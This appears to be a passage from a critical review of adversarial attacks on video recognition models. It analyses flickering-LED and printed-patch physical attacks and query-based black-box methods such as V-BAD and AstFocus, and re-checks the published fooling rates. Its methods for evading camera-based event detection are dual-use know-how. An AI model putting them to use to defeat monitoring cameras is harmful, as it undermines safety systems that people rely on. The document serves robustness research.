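Smoothing adds another complication because its result depends on the scores as well as the labels. Suppose that in six of the eight windows "fall" scores 0.45 and "sit down" scores 0.50, while in the other two "fall" scores 0.90 and "sit down" scores 0.05. The attack has fooled 75% of the clips, but the averages are 0.56 for "fall" and 0.39 for "sit down", so the system still reports a fall. If a stronger attack makes the six fooled windows score 0.05 for "fall" and 0.90 for "sit down", the averages become 0.26 and 0.69 and the system misses the fall, even though the clip-level fooling rate is still 75%.

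To measure missed events, a tester would have to run the whole system, including its smoothing and alert rule, on long recordings in which events begin and end. The test framework of Plinskiy and colleagues doesn't do this either, since it gives each video a single label.

### Flickering light

An attacker with no access to the stream can still change what the camera films. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) did this with coloured light. They mainly tested I3D, which handles time much as C3D does but takes in 90 frames at once. They trained and tested on Kinetics-400 and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

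One attack adds the same colour to every pixel in a frame and changes that colour from one frame to the next. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker can choose only 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million if every colour value could change separately. But because the added colour is uniform across each frame, an ordinary lamp can produce a similar effect.

Pony and colleagues measure visibility in two ways, both as percentages of the full colour range. Thickness is the average size of the change, so it is the MAP on a different scale. Roughness is the average difference between the changes in neighbouring frames. A constant brightening by 10 levels out of 255 has a thickness of 3.9% and a roughness of zero. A change that alternates between +5 and −5 levels would flicker, with half that thickness but a roughness of 3.9%.

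They show the trade-off on a video of a man juggling. When they minimised thickness, they fooled I3D with a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. When they minimised roughness instead, the thickness was 7.45% and the roughness 2.20%. They judged the smoother perturbation less noticeable, although its thickness (MAP) was two and a half times as large. They report no test with viewers, but their impression is a good reason not to rely on MAP alone for video.

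Perturbations made for individual videos fooled I3D every time, with an average thickness of 1.0%. A universal perturbation fooled it on 93.0% of a sample of 5,000 videos not used to compute it, but its thickness was 15.5%, a MAP of about 40 levels, which is easily visible. The universal perturbation also had to start on the right frame. When Pony and colleagues trained it to work from any starting point, as the cyclic pattern does, the fooling rate dropped to 83.1%.

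The table gives the fooling rates on I3D for the universal perturbation and for the most effective random flicker tested, which jumps between the perturbation's lowest and highest values.

| Largest change allowed | Random flicker | Computed flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of colour range | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

At the largest setting, random flicker fools the model on nearly half the videos, so about half of the attack's 93.0% fooling rate comes from I3D's weakness to strong flicker of any kind. A faulty lamp might cause some of the same errors. The attacker gains the other 45 points by computing the pattern. Li and colleagues compare their attack with unaltered video but not with random noise of equal strength, so their results can't be divided this way.

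For the physical trial, Pony and colleagues put a colour LED bulb in a room and controlled it over Wi-Fi. A camera filmed a person at 25 frames a second, and a computer ran I3D twice a second on the latest 90 frames. They kept the bulb at about half its full brightness so that the pattern could dim the room as well as brighten it, and adjusted the colours to suit the camera. They also smoothed the pattern, because the bulb can't change colour instantly.

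Researchers tested two versions of the flickering-bulb attack. For the first, they filmed a scene without the attack, computed a flicker pattern from the recording, and played the pattern in a similar scene where the person's position and clothes were different. The second used a universal pattern that required no knowledge of the scene but was visible to people in the room. In the plotted example, I3D labels a person as ironing until the bulb begins to flicker, then switches to "drawing".

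This plot follows the model's output over time, so it comes closer to testing for missed events than a table of clip results does. It also shows a delay at the start and end of the attack, because I3D's 90-frame memory takes 3.6 seconds to fill. To hide a short action completely, the attacker would have to leave the lamp flickering all the time, or know when the action was coming and start the lamp several seconds early.

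The trial was only a demonstration. Pony and colleagues don't say how many scenes they filmed or how often the attack worked in the room, and they report no comparisons between distances or between rooms with different lighting. The 83.1% is a digital result, and the trial doesn't show how close a physical attack would come to it.

### Printed patterns

There are still few physical tests of video recognition. Most earlier attacks with projectors, lasers and shadows dealt with specific tasks such as recognising traffic signs, according to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026). In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe physical attacks on video models as largely unexplored and provide the best recent test.

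In a physical attack, the attacker prints a small pattern and sticks it on an object, which then moves, tilts and disappears behind people's hands while the camera moves too. The attacker has to design the pattern without knowing how the camera will see it, which is a bit like the clip-boundary problem, but in space instead of time. In digital tests on kitchen videos, the attacker had full knowledge of three models that predict the next action. A pattern trained at a fixed position in the picture fooled them on an average of 6.6% of unseen clips. Training it along the real movements of objects raised this to 41.1%.

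The physical test targeted a model called V-JEPA2-L. For each sample, the scene was filmed without a patch, with the printed pattern, and with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. The white patch was a control, because anything stuck on an object may confuse a model a little. The printed pattern fooled V-JEPA2-L on 28.2% of the videos that it had first labelled correctly, and on 32.1% when the task was to predict the next action. Patches made with an older method fooled it on 23.1% and 28.6%, respectively.

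The real-world collection has 348 clips, but these rates appear to come from far fewer, and Xia and colleagues don't state how many. The smallest counts that would give their percentages are 11 of 39 for recognition and 9 of 28 for prediction. If those are the actual counts, their method beat the older one by two videos in recognition and one in prediction, and the 95% Wilson interval for the recognition rate runs from 17% to 44%. The result is still decent evidence that a printed pattern can fool a current video model on some real recordings, but poor evidence about which method of making the pattern is better.

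Blur weakened the attack in simulations, particularly when the task was to predict the next action. This may matter for cheap or badly focused security cameras, which the researchers did not test. They did check with human viewers that people could still tell what was happening in the videos. A small MAP would mean little here because the pattern is meant to be in plain view.

Physical tests are hard to repeat fairly because no two recordings are identical. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that many researchers judge physical attacks by eye, or report success rates that don't allow a fair comparison of patches. It describes a more controlled test, with life-sized cardboard figures and patches shown on a screen in a laboratory with fixed lighting. Xia and colleagues record how their patch moves in each video so that other researchers can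 digitally place a new pattern in the same footage. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real scene on a computer, then varies the camera's view of one fixed patch. This allows many more viewing conditions than anyone could film, but the results depend on how accurate the reconstruction is.

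## Testing a model through its outputs: V-BAD to AstFocus

Most of the attacks on live streams assumed that the attacker had the model's parameters. An attacker using a commercial video service gets only a label, usually with a confidence score, and has to upload altered videos repeatedly to find which changes lower that score. Attacks that rely on repeated uploads differ mainly in how they try to reduce the number needed.

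### Estimating the gradient from scores

Wei and colleagues describe the standard method as the baseline for AstFocus. The attack draws a pattern u, with one random number for each colour value in the clip, and multiplies it by a small factor Δ. It then submits the clip twice, once with the scaled pattern added and once with it subtracted. If the score for the correct label is 0.9003 after adding and 0.8997 after subtracting, adding the pattern raises the score, so the attacker should subtract it.

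A single pattern is a poor guide, so the attack tries many and combines them, weighting each one by the score it produced:

g ≈ (1 ÷ nΔ) × [u₁ × P(y | X + Δu₁) + … + uₙ × P(y | X + Δuₙ)]

Here X is the current clip, y is its correct label, P is the score the model gives that label, and n is the number of queries. Half of the patterns are the negatives of the other half, so each pair contributes one pattern times the difference between the pair's two scores. Researchers call this technique natural evolution strategies (NES), and its result, g, estimates the gradient of the score.

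The attack then takes a small step within the perturbation budget, as a white-box attack does, but uses g in place of the true gradient. It repeats this process until the label changes. A targeted attack does the same but raises the score of the chosen label. Wei and colleagues set n to 60, so each round takes about 60 queries, and their limit of 15,000 queries allows about 250 rounds.

Researchers run these tests on their own copies of the models, and a real service might be harder to probe. Wei and colleagues set Δ to 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the smaller Δ is about 0.00026 of one level on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary video file stores only whole levels, so rounding would erase the pattern and make the two uploads identical. A similar problem would arise if the service rounded its scores to two decimal places,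 since 0.9003 and 0.8997 both become 0.90. An attacker could use stronger patterns, but then the query counts in these papers might not apply.

### The cost of dimension

A C3D clip of 16 frames holds 602,112 colour values, so 30 pairs of random patterns reveal little about them. In the toy model from the start, the weights all have the same magnitude, and an attacker who knows their signs can lower the margin by 6.02 by moving every value one level. An attacker who estimates the signs from 30 pairs gets only about 50.3% of them right, so the same move lowers the margin by about 0.034 on average. At that rate, overcoming the margin of 5 takes about 150 rounds, or 9,000 queries, even with no limit on the total change.

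Real gradient estimates are about as poor. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared estimated gradients with true ones on 50 UCF-101 videos. Estimates made separately for every pixel scored 0.003, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The attacks mostly worked anyway, so they conclude that an attacker doesn't need a very accurate gradient.

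An attacker can also alter less of the video. A patch of 65 by 65 pixels in each of ten frames gives 126,750 colour values in total, about a fifth of the whole clip. Attacking a smaller region improves the estimate but leaves fewer values to change. In the toy model, 60 queries now lower the margin by only about 0.016, but the total change to the video is about a fifth as large, so each unit of MAP lowers the margin more than twice as much. Concentrating the attack therefore reduces MAP almost automatically. Whether it also saves queries depends on how a real network responds, which has to be tested by experiment.

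### V-BAD: guess on image models, then correct

V-BAD, the attack by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, estimates fewer directions by guessing most of the pattern in advance. It first passes the video's frames through public models that recognise objects in photographs. The attacker has these models' parameters and can compute how to change each pixel to disturb their internal features. V-BAD keeps only the sign of each change, then divides each frame into 64 patches and uses NES to estimate one weight for each patch, at 48 queries a round. A 32-frame clip has 2,048 weights, far fewer than its colour values.

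Before correction, the guesses' similarity to the true gradient was −0.0003, so on average they pointed very slightly the wrong way. Giving a patch a negative weight corrects a consistently wrong guess by reversing it. After correction, the similarity was 0.0047, about one and a half times that of the pixel-by-pixel estimate.

Targeted attacks face another difficulty, because the service returns a score only for its top label. If the top label is "bowling", the attacker can't see the score for "writing on board" and can't tell whether a change has raised it. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of someone writing on a board and gradually turns it into the bowling video while keeping "writing on board" as the top label. It stops when every colour value is within 5% of the full range, or about 13 levels, of the corresponding value in the bowling video.

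Jiang, Ma and colleagues compared several starting patterns on videos from 20 UCF-101 categories, with a limit of 300,000 queries. They averaged queries over successful attacks only. The average in the last column includes failed attacks, assuming each used the full limit.

| Starting pattern | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 95% | 107,499 | 117,124 |
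| Same sign everywhere | 70% | 51,786 | 126,250 |
| One image model | 100% | 57,361 | 57,361 |
| Three image models | 100% | 49,797 | 49,797 |

Using the same sign everywhere is the least efficient option when failed attacks are counted, though it appears twice as efficient as random signs when they are excluded. Using the image models improves efficiency under both counts. The shape of the patches also matters. With patches made of scattered pixels instead of adjacent ones, the attack needed 77,881 queries, presumably because scattering destroys any local structure in the guess.

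V-BAD's advantage over the pixel-by-pixel method was largest on CNN+LSTM, a model that passes each frame through an image network and feeds the results in order to a second network, which retains information from earlier frames. In untargeted attacks on this model with UCF-101, V-BAD needed 784 queries on average, compared with 12,628 for the pixel-by-pixel method. On I3D, which processes space and time together, the averages were 3,642 and 11,571. The advantage was probably larger on CNN+LSTM because V-BAD bases its guess on models trained on photographs, and CNN+LSTM also processes each frame as a separate image.

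### The heuristic attack: fewer frames, smaller regions

In the same year, Wei, Chen and colleagues introduced a heuristic attack that builds on a method for image models from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018). The method starts with a change large enough to cause an error and then shrinks that change, rather than pushing a correctly labelled clip towards an error. The attacker takes a second video with a different label and treats the difference between the two videos as a direction. A search then finds the shortest distance along that direction at which the label flips. The attacker tilts the direction at random, checks whether the distance has shrunk, and uses the results to estimate a gradient of the distance.

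The heuristic attack adds a way to choose frames. It restores each altered frame in turn and checks whether the model still gives the wrong label with a high score. If so, the change to that frame contributed little, and the attack can drop it. The attack also alters only the parts of each frame that stand out, usually the foreground, which it finds with standard image-processing software. The table gives the median number of queries for C3D on UCF-101, where every version fooled the model on every video.

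| Where the attack may change the clip | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 17,998 | 207,945 |
| Selected frames | 16,292 | 313,229 |
| Selected frames and regions | 12,940 | 167,217 |

Choosing which frames to attack can use more queries than it saves. Wei, Chen and colleagues found that this choice took about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks but almost 40% in targeted ones. Subtracting that share from 313,229 queries leaves about 189,000, only slightly fewer than attacking every frame takes.

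Choosing regions requires no queries, because the software uses only the picture, and it produced most of the saving. In the targeted attacks, however, it raised the MAP from 7.8 to 10.9. Wei, Chen and colleagues suggest that the foreground of the original clip may matter little for the label the attacker wants. If the target is "swimming", for example, it could be more useful to change the background, where water would be.

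### AstFocus: learning where to attack

Wei and colleagues designed AstFocus to choose frames and regions together, without a separate search. It adds two small neural networks, called agents, to the NES baseline. One selects which frames to alter, and the other selects one patch of 65 by 65 pixels in each frame. NES then estimates the gradient only for the chosen patches in the chosen frames, the attack takes one step, and both agents adjust their choices before the next round. The agents learn during the attack on each video, so they need no training against the tested model beforehand.

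Both agents receive a reward when the correct label loses ground to its closest rival. The attack computes

V = exp(rival's score − correct label's score)

after each step, and the reward is the relative growth in V. Suppose the scores are 0.60 for "fall" and 0.20 for "sit down", so V is about 0.67. If a step changes them to 0.55 and 0.27, V rises to about 0.76 and the reward is 0.13. Once V passes 1, the rival has overtaken the correct label and the attack has succeeded.

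This formula needs the scores of two labels, although Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the top one. The targeted version has the same problem because it uses the chosen label's score from the start. V-BAD avoids this by beginning with a video of the target class, but the description of AstFocus includes no such step. As described, AstFocus seems to need a service that returns at least two scores, and probably more for targeted attacks. Many services might do that, but it gives the attacker more information than V-BAD's stated rules allow.

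The agents also receive rewards that do not depend on the tested model. The region agent receives one if its patch contains the outline of an object. The frame agent receives one for choosing about ten frames and another for how well those frames represent the whole video.

To measure what each part contributes, Wei and colleagues attacked C3D on 20 videos from HMDB-51, with no target label. They also ran a version that chose frames and patches at random in each round.

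| Version | Fooling rate | Mean queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, whole clip | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Region agent only | 88.3% | 2,670 | 4.21 |
| Frame agent only | 93.3% | 2,757 | 4.53 |
| Random frames and regions | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Both agents | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

The full attack beats the baseline on every measure. But choosing at random where to alter the video already accounts for 1,030 of the 1,435 queries saved, 2.75 of the 3.02 points by which the MAP fell, and about half of the gain in fooling rate. So most of the savings seem to come from altering less of the video in each round, and learning where to alter it adds a smaller improvement.

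The agents also learned surprisingly little from the tested model. With only the reward based on the model's scores, AstFocus fooled C3D on 76.7% of the videos and needed 3,780 queries, worse than choosing at random. Adding the reward for objects raised the fooling rate to 91.7%, and adding the two rewards for frames raised it to 100%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because without the frame rewards nothing holds the number of frames near ten. Still, it suggests that much of the attack's success comes from general knowledge about pictures, as it did in the heuristic attack.

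These results all come from 20 videos. Even when an attack succeeds on all 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 84% to 100%. If the full attack fooled C3D on five videos that the baseline couldn't, and the reverse never happened, two equally effective attacks would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The number of repeats is also unclear. Wei and colleagues say they ran each version five times, but five runs on 20 videos must average to a whole-number percentage, and they report a figure of 73.3% ± 2.9. That figure fits three runs that fooled the model on 15, 15 and 14 videos.

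They had also tuned the patch size, the number of frames and the reward weights on 20 HMDB-51 videos against C3D, so the ablation shows AstFocus under favourable conditions. The main test, on 50 HMDB-51 videos, is a better guide to its performance on new footage. In that test, AstFocus fooled C3D on 92% of the videos and needed 3,628 queries.

### What the query limit changes

The two papers that tested V-BAD reported very different success rates. Jiang, Ma and colleagues reported targeted success rates above 93%, with average query counts between about 34,000 and 84,000. Wei and colleagues later ran the released code with a limit of 30,000 queries and got success rates between 34% and 64%.

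| | Jiang, Ma and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested models | I3D, CNN+LSTM | C3D, TSN, TSM, SlowFast |
| Query limit, untargeted | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| Query limit, targeted | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Fooling rate, untargeted | 100% | 72% to 92% |
| Fooling rate, targeted | 93% to 100% | 34% to 64% |
| Videos in the query average | Fooled ones only | All |

At one query per second, 30,000 queries take a little over eight hours, and V-BAD's highest original average query count takes 23 hours. The lower limit suits a test of what an attacker with limited access could do, while the higher one suits a test of the model itself.

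For targeted attacks, the lower query limit must explain a good part of the difference, since even the lowest of the original average query counts exceeds it. It explains the untargeted results much less well. V-BAD originally fooled I3D on every Kinetics-400 video in the test, using 1,012 queries on average, which means at most 7% of the videos could have needed more than 15,000. Yet under the limit of 15,000, V-BAD failed on 8% to 22% of Kinetics videos, depending on the model, so something else must have contributed.

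Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results for V-BAD differ. They tested different models, and Jiang, Ma and colleagues used clips of 32 or 64 frames. Jiang, Ma and colleagues also state how much V-BAD could change each colour value, whereas Wei and colleagues give no such limit for their comparison. Settings that suit 300,000 queries may work poorly with 15,000, and Wei and colleagues report tuning only their own attack.

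The two sets of query averages aren't comparable either. On TSM with UCF-101, Wei and colleagues report an average of 15,304 queries for targeted V-BAD and a fooling rate of 63%. If every failure used the full 30,000 queries, the successful attacks averaged about 6,700. Comparing this figure with the original averages doesn't show that V-BAD had become faster, because a low limit counts slow successes as failures and so removes them from the average.

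Results for the heuristic attack are easier to compare because both groups tested it on C3D networks with identical clean accuracies (85.88% on UCF-101 and 59.57% on HMDB-51), so they probably used the same ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues reported a median of 12,940 queries for untargeted attacks on UCF-101. At least half of the attacks should then finish within 15,000 queries, but Wei and colleagues later reported a fooling rate of only 30% at that limit. On HMDB-51, the median was 10,616 queries and the later fooling rate was 42%.

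The cause may be how success is defined. The heuristic attack starts with a clip that the model already mislabels and uses its queries to make the change smaller, so its fooling rate is 100% if any change is acceptable. Under a stricter limit, the same run counts as a failure until the change has shrunk enough. A fooling rate for this kind of attack therefore means almost nothing unless the tester also reports how small the change must be.

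### When the service returns only a label

NES fails if the service returns no score, because both uploads in a pair almost always get the same label. The method behind the heuristic attack still works, because the distance at which the label flips usually changes smoothly with direction. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* introduced it for this situation. Its weakness is that measuring each distance takes about ten queries, if a range of 64 levels is repeatedly halved down to 0.1, so trying 20 directions takes about 200.

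In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much less effective an attack that normally uses scores becomes without them. The attack, BSCA, places lines of text over the video, like the viewer comments that scroll across videos on some websites. They ran it on three models and two datasets, with and without scores. Without scores, its fooling rate fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, which used the TPN model and the Kinetics-400 dataset, it rose from 64.9% to 67.6%. Hiding the scores therefore gives a service some protection, but not much against this attack.

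The STDE attack needs only the model's predicted labels. It covers parts of some frames with rectangles cut from another video. It keeps 15 candidate arrangements, combines and mutates them, and replaces the worst candidate whenever a new one is better. An arrangement that doesn't fool the model counts as worthless, and among those that do, smaller patches generally rank higher. With limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones, STDE fooled all three models on every video, using between 1,800 and 8,310 queries on average.

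STDE starts from patch arrangements that already fool the model and keeps only those that do, so it can hardly fail once it has started. This makes its 100% fooling rate less impressive than it looks. The share of the video that the patches cover is a more useful measure, and it ranged from 0.7% to 6.1% for untargeted attacks and from 7% to 26% for targeted attacks.

It is also unclear whether a successful targeted attack always causes an error. If an attacker replaces a quarter of a surfing video with pieces of a billiards video and the model labels it "billiards", the video does contain some billiards. The correct label is debatable, as it is for a Kinetics clip of somebody texting while driving. The untargeted results are better evidence of a weakness, particularly for the Non-local model, where patches covering about 1% of the video were enough to fool it.

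*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes high query numbers as a continuing problem, even for attacks that search a smaller space. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) shrinks the space much further than AstFocus does, by building the whole perturbation as the product of four short lists of numbers, one each for width, height, colour and time. For a C3D clip, the lists hold 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers, compared with 602,112 for a full perturbation. The drawback is that every frame gets the same pattern, and only its strength and sign can change between frames.

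TenAd uses only labels, but Haghjooei and Rezghi report that on C3D, with UCF-101 and HMDB-51, it succeeds more often and with fewer queries than V-BAD and the heuristic attack, which both use scores. This is plausible because flat, repetitive changes such as flickering light can also fool video models. But they tested only one older network, so it is unclear whether a perturbation defined by 243 numbers is enough to fool a newer one.

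Haghjooei and Rezghi also argue that MAP is a poor measure of visibility. In one example, they added 256 to every colour value and found that C3D gave wrong labels, although they judged the altered frames almost identical to the originals despite the enormous MAP. But ordinary video files can't store values above 255. If the display software wrapped these values round to start again from 0, adding 256 would have changed nothing on the screen, while the model received numbers far outside the range in its training data. A tester can avoid this problem by saving the altered clip as a normal video file and running the model on that file.

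## Do model rankings hold across datasets and papers?

Someone choosing a video model for a camera system would want to know which one best resists attack. Wei and colleagues ran seven query-based attacks, including their own AstFocus, on C3D, TSN, TSM and SlowFast, and concluded that C3D was more robust than the other three under every attack. They suggest studying its structure for ways to design robust models. Their results support the conclusion about C3D well on UCF-101, partly on HMDB-51 and hardly at all on Kinetics-400.

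### Which model each attack fooled least

The comparison includes four attacks besides AstFocus, V-BAD and the heuristic attack. The Sparse attack and RLSB train an agent to choose frames, and RLSB also restricts the change to regions that stand out. The Motion-sampler attack shapes its random patterns to follow the movement in the video. GEO-TRAP shifts and resizes a pattern from frame to frame. The table shows which model had the lowest fooling rate when any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

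| Attack | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | C3D | SlowFast | TSM |
| Heuristic | C3D | C3D | C3D |
| Sparse | C3D | C3D | TSN |
| Motion-sampler | C3D | C3D | TSM |
| GEO-TRAP | C3D and TSN | SlowFast | TSN |
| RLSB | C3D | C3D | C3D |
| AstFocus | C3D | C3D | TSM |
| **C3D lowest** | **7 of 7** | **5 of 7** | **2 of 7** |

On Kinetics-400, C3D had the highest fooling rate of the four models under three attacks and tied for the highest under AstFocus. Averaging each attack's rates over the three datasets gives more support to the claim that C3D is the hardest to fool, but C3D has the lowest average rate under only five of the seven attacks.

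Wei and colleagues also say that C3D takes more queries to fool than other models. It took the most queries under all seven attacks on UCF-101, but under only three on HMDB-51. On Kinetics-400, it took the most under only one attack, and TSM took the most under the other six.

The ranking changes again when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Five of the attacks produced targeted results within the query limit, which gives 15 comparisons over the three datasets. C3D had the lowest fooling rate in two of them and TSN in ten. AstFocus alone shows the difference:

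| Model | UCF-101, untargeted / targeted | HMDB-51, untargeted / targeted | Kinetics-400, untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 90% / 88% | 92% / 86% | 100% / 92% |
| TSN | 99% / 76% | 96% / 74% | 100% / 90% |
| TSM | 96% / 100% | 100% / 92% | 96% / 88% |
| SlowFast | 93% / 85% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 98% |

The top place among attacks is much more stable than the model rankings. AstFocus had the highest fooling rate in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and aim. Its lead is sometimes smaller than the "at least 5%" that Wei and colleagues claim, and is only two points for targeted attacks on C3D with Kinetics-400. They also tuned only their own attack. Still, these results are better evidence for choosing an attack than for choosing a model to install.

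### How much could be luck

On HMDB-51, AstFocus fooled C3D on 46 of 50 videos (92%) and SlowFast on 48 (96%). This difference is too small to show which model is easier to fool. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap, running from about 81% to 97% for C3D and from 87% to 99% for SlowFast. Comparing the models video by video wouldn't settle the question either. Even if they differed only on the two extra videos, both differences would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

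Agreement among the seven attacks is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent tests, because they all use the same videos and trained networks, and several estimate gradients in similar ways. If the sample happens to contain videos on which C3D is unusually confident, C3D will be harder to fool on those videos with any of the seven attacks.

The gaps on UCF-101 are large enough that C3D probably was harder to fool than the other models, at least with these trained networks and attacks that had no target label. RLSB fooled C3D on 68 of 100 videos and SlowFast on 85, and C3D's average fooling rate across the seven attacks was more than nine percentage points below any other model's.

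Wei and colleagues say they sampled 400 videos for Kinetics-400, which should make those results the most precise, but the fooling rates fit a sample of 50 much better. All 48 rates are even whole percentages, whereas about half should round to odd numbers with 400 videos. The HMDB-51 rates are also all even, because each of the 50 videos in that sample is worth two percentage points.

The sample size matters for what the figures can show. AstFocus fooled TSM on 96% of the Kinetics videos and the other three models on 100%. With 400 videos, TSM would have resisted on 16 that fooled every other model, which could hardly be luck. With 50 it would have resisted on two. The largest gap between two models in the untargeted Kinetics tests is harder to explain away. The Sparse attack fooled C3D on 78% of the videos and TSN on 54%, and two samples of 50 would differ by that much only about 1% of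 the time if the models were equally robust. (Picking out the largest gap after seeing the results does make it look a little more impressive than it is.)

### What might explain the reversal

The same four architectures are tested on each dataset, so architecture alone can't explain why C3D moves from first place to joint last. The next table shows each model's clean accuracy and its average fooling rate over the seven untargeted attacks.

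| Model | UCF-101, clean / fooled | HMDB-51, clean / fooled | Kinetics-400, clean / fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 86% / 63% | 60% / 67% | 54% / 83% |
| TSN | 83% / 78% | 56% / 84% | 70% / 82% |
| TSM | 95% / 77% | 75% / 82% | 72% / 79% |
| SlowFast | 93% / 73% | 66% / 73% | 74% / 83% |

On each dataset, the least accurate model has the highest average fooling rate or ties for it. The choice of test videos might contribute. If a video qualified only when all four models labeled it correctly, at most 54% of the Kinetics test videos could qualify, because C3D gets the rest wrong. The more accurate models probably label many of the qualifying videos correctly by a wide margin, while C3D must label some of them correctly by a narrow one. But accuracy doesn't explain the rest of the table. C3D is the third most accurate model on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, yet the attacks fooled it least there. They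 fooled TSM, the most accurate on both, almost as often as TSN.

The trained weights are another possible cause. Wei and colleagues took the weights for TSN, TSM and SlowFast from MMAction2, a public software toolbox. MMAction2 offered C3D weights only for UCF-101, so they took the C3D weights for all three datasets from another release. C3D therefore probably differs from the other models in training as well as design.

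The model that Wei and colleagues call C3D may be a different network. They cite *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* (Hara, Kataoka and Satoh, 2017) for it, but that paper uses the name C3D for an older network by Tran and colleagues. Hara and colleagues built their own networks mainly from 3D ResNets, a later design in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. Their smallest, ResNet-18, scored 54.2% on Kinetics, the same accuracy that Wei and colleagues give for C3D. On UCF-101 and HMDB-51 the accuracies differ by about one and a half and three points, which different splits between training and test videos might explain. This evidence is circumstantial, but anyone who follows the advice to study C3D's structure should first find out which network the attacks were run on.

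Clip length and resolution may also affect the rankings. The networks of Hara and colleagues read 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, and lengthening the clips to 64 frames raised their best network's accuracy on HMDB-51 from 63.8% to 70.2%. Wei and colleagues don't give the clip length or resolution for each of their four models. An AstFocus patch of 65 by 65 pixels covers about a third of a 112-pixel square frame but only 8% of a 224-pixel one, so the same patch size could produce quite different attacks. Wei and colleagues chose the patch size by testing on C3D with HMDB-51, which should, if anything, have made C3D look weaker on that dataset.

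Video length also differs between the datasets. According to Hara and colleagues, the average video lasts about 3 seconds in HMDB-51, 7 in UCF-101 and 10 in Kinetics. A 16-frame clip lasts about half a second, roughly a sixth of an HMDB-51 video and a twentieth of a Kinetics one. A model that scores only one clip may make less confident predictions on Kinetics, although averaging over many clips would reduce the problem.

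The published results can't separate these explanations, because the footage, the number of labels, the trained weights and the clean accuracy all change together from one dataset to the next.

### A check on the query averages

Since Wei and colleagues average queries over all test videos, readers can check the averages against the fooling rates. If every failed attack uses the full query limit, then:

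mean queries ≥ (1 − fooling rate) × query limit

The mean would equal the right-hand side only if the successful attacks needed no queries at all. For targeted attacks the limit was 30,000. Applying the formula to all 144 published averages turns up three that are too low, all from targeted RLSB attacks:

| Model and dataset | Fooling rate | Lowest possible mean | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|
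| TSM, HMDB-51 | 28% | 21,600 | 20,171 |
| TSN, HMDB-51 | 22% | 23,400 | 22,718 |
| TSM, Kinetics-400 | 26% | 22,200 | 21,724 |

For TSM on HMDB-51, the 36 failed attacks averaged at most 28,015 queries, even if the 14 successful ones used none. So some failed attacks must have stopped early, or the paper counts them differently from the way it describes. RLSB had no public code, and Wei and colleagues wrote their own version from its description, so any early stopping could come from the original attack or from their version.

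At least one of the other attacks is known to stop early. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, the paper by Li, Aich and colleagues that introduced GEO-TRAP, reports that the heuristic attack's gradient estimate becomes zero after a number of rounds, so the attack makes no more queries and fails. An attack that stops early looks more efficient than one that continues, unless the tester counts every failure as using the full query limit.

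One more entry passes the check but looks odd. GEO-TRAP fooled TSN on 75% of the UCF-101 videos with an average of 3,782 queries. Failures at the 15,000-query limit contribute 3,750 to that average, leaving only about 43 queries per success. The table also lists 3,782 for TSM, which was fooled on 88% of the videos, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

### The same attack in two papers

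Li, Aich and colleagues tested GEO-TRAP on their own C3D and SlowFast networks, so readers can check whether a result holds in a different laboratory. The table uses their figures for UCF-101 with a perturbation budget of 10 levels.

| Test | Li, Aich and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| C3D, untargeted | 86.2%, 11,490 queries | 75%, 7,045 queries |
| SlowFast, untargeted | 98.8%, 1,547 queries | 84%, 4,334 queries |
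| C3D, targeted | 85.8%, 71,820 queries | 77%, 17,340 queries |
| SlowFast, targeted | 95.0%, 21,878 queries | 62%, 16,506 queries |

The numbers don't hold across the two papers. The networks had different clean accuracies (78.8% against 85.9% for C3D, and 85.4% against 92.8% for SlowFast), and the targeted averages show that Li, Aich and colleagues allowed far more than 30,000 queries. But in both papers C3D is harder to fool than SlowFast when any wrong label counts as success. Agreement between separately trained networks is stronger evidence than another attack on the same ones, so this part of the original claim has some independent support on UCF-101.

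The papers disagree on whether C3D or SlowFast is harder to fool with targeted attacks, and only Wei and colleagues find that it is SlowFast. The perturbation budget can also change the order. When Li, Aich and colleagues raised theirs to 16 levels, the targeted fooling rate rose to 98.0% on C3D and stayed at 95.0% on SlowFast, although C3D still took about twice as many queries.

Chance affects the average number of queries a lot. Li, Aich and colleagues ran one targeted GEO-TRAP test five times, with new random patterns and target labels each time. The attack succeeded on every video in all five runs, but the average number of queries ranged from 5,758 to 11,782. Wei and colleagues left run-to-run variation out of their main comparison because AstFocus had varied little in an earlier test on C3D, but that doesn't show that the six rival attacks vary as little.

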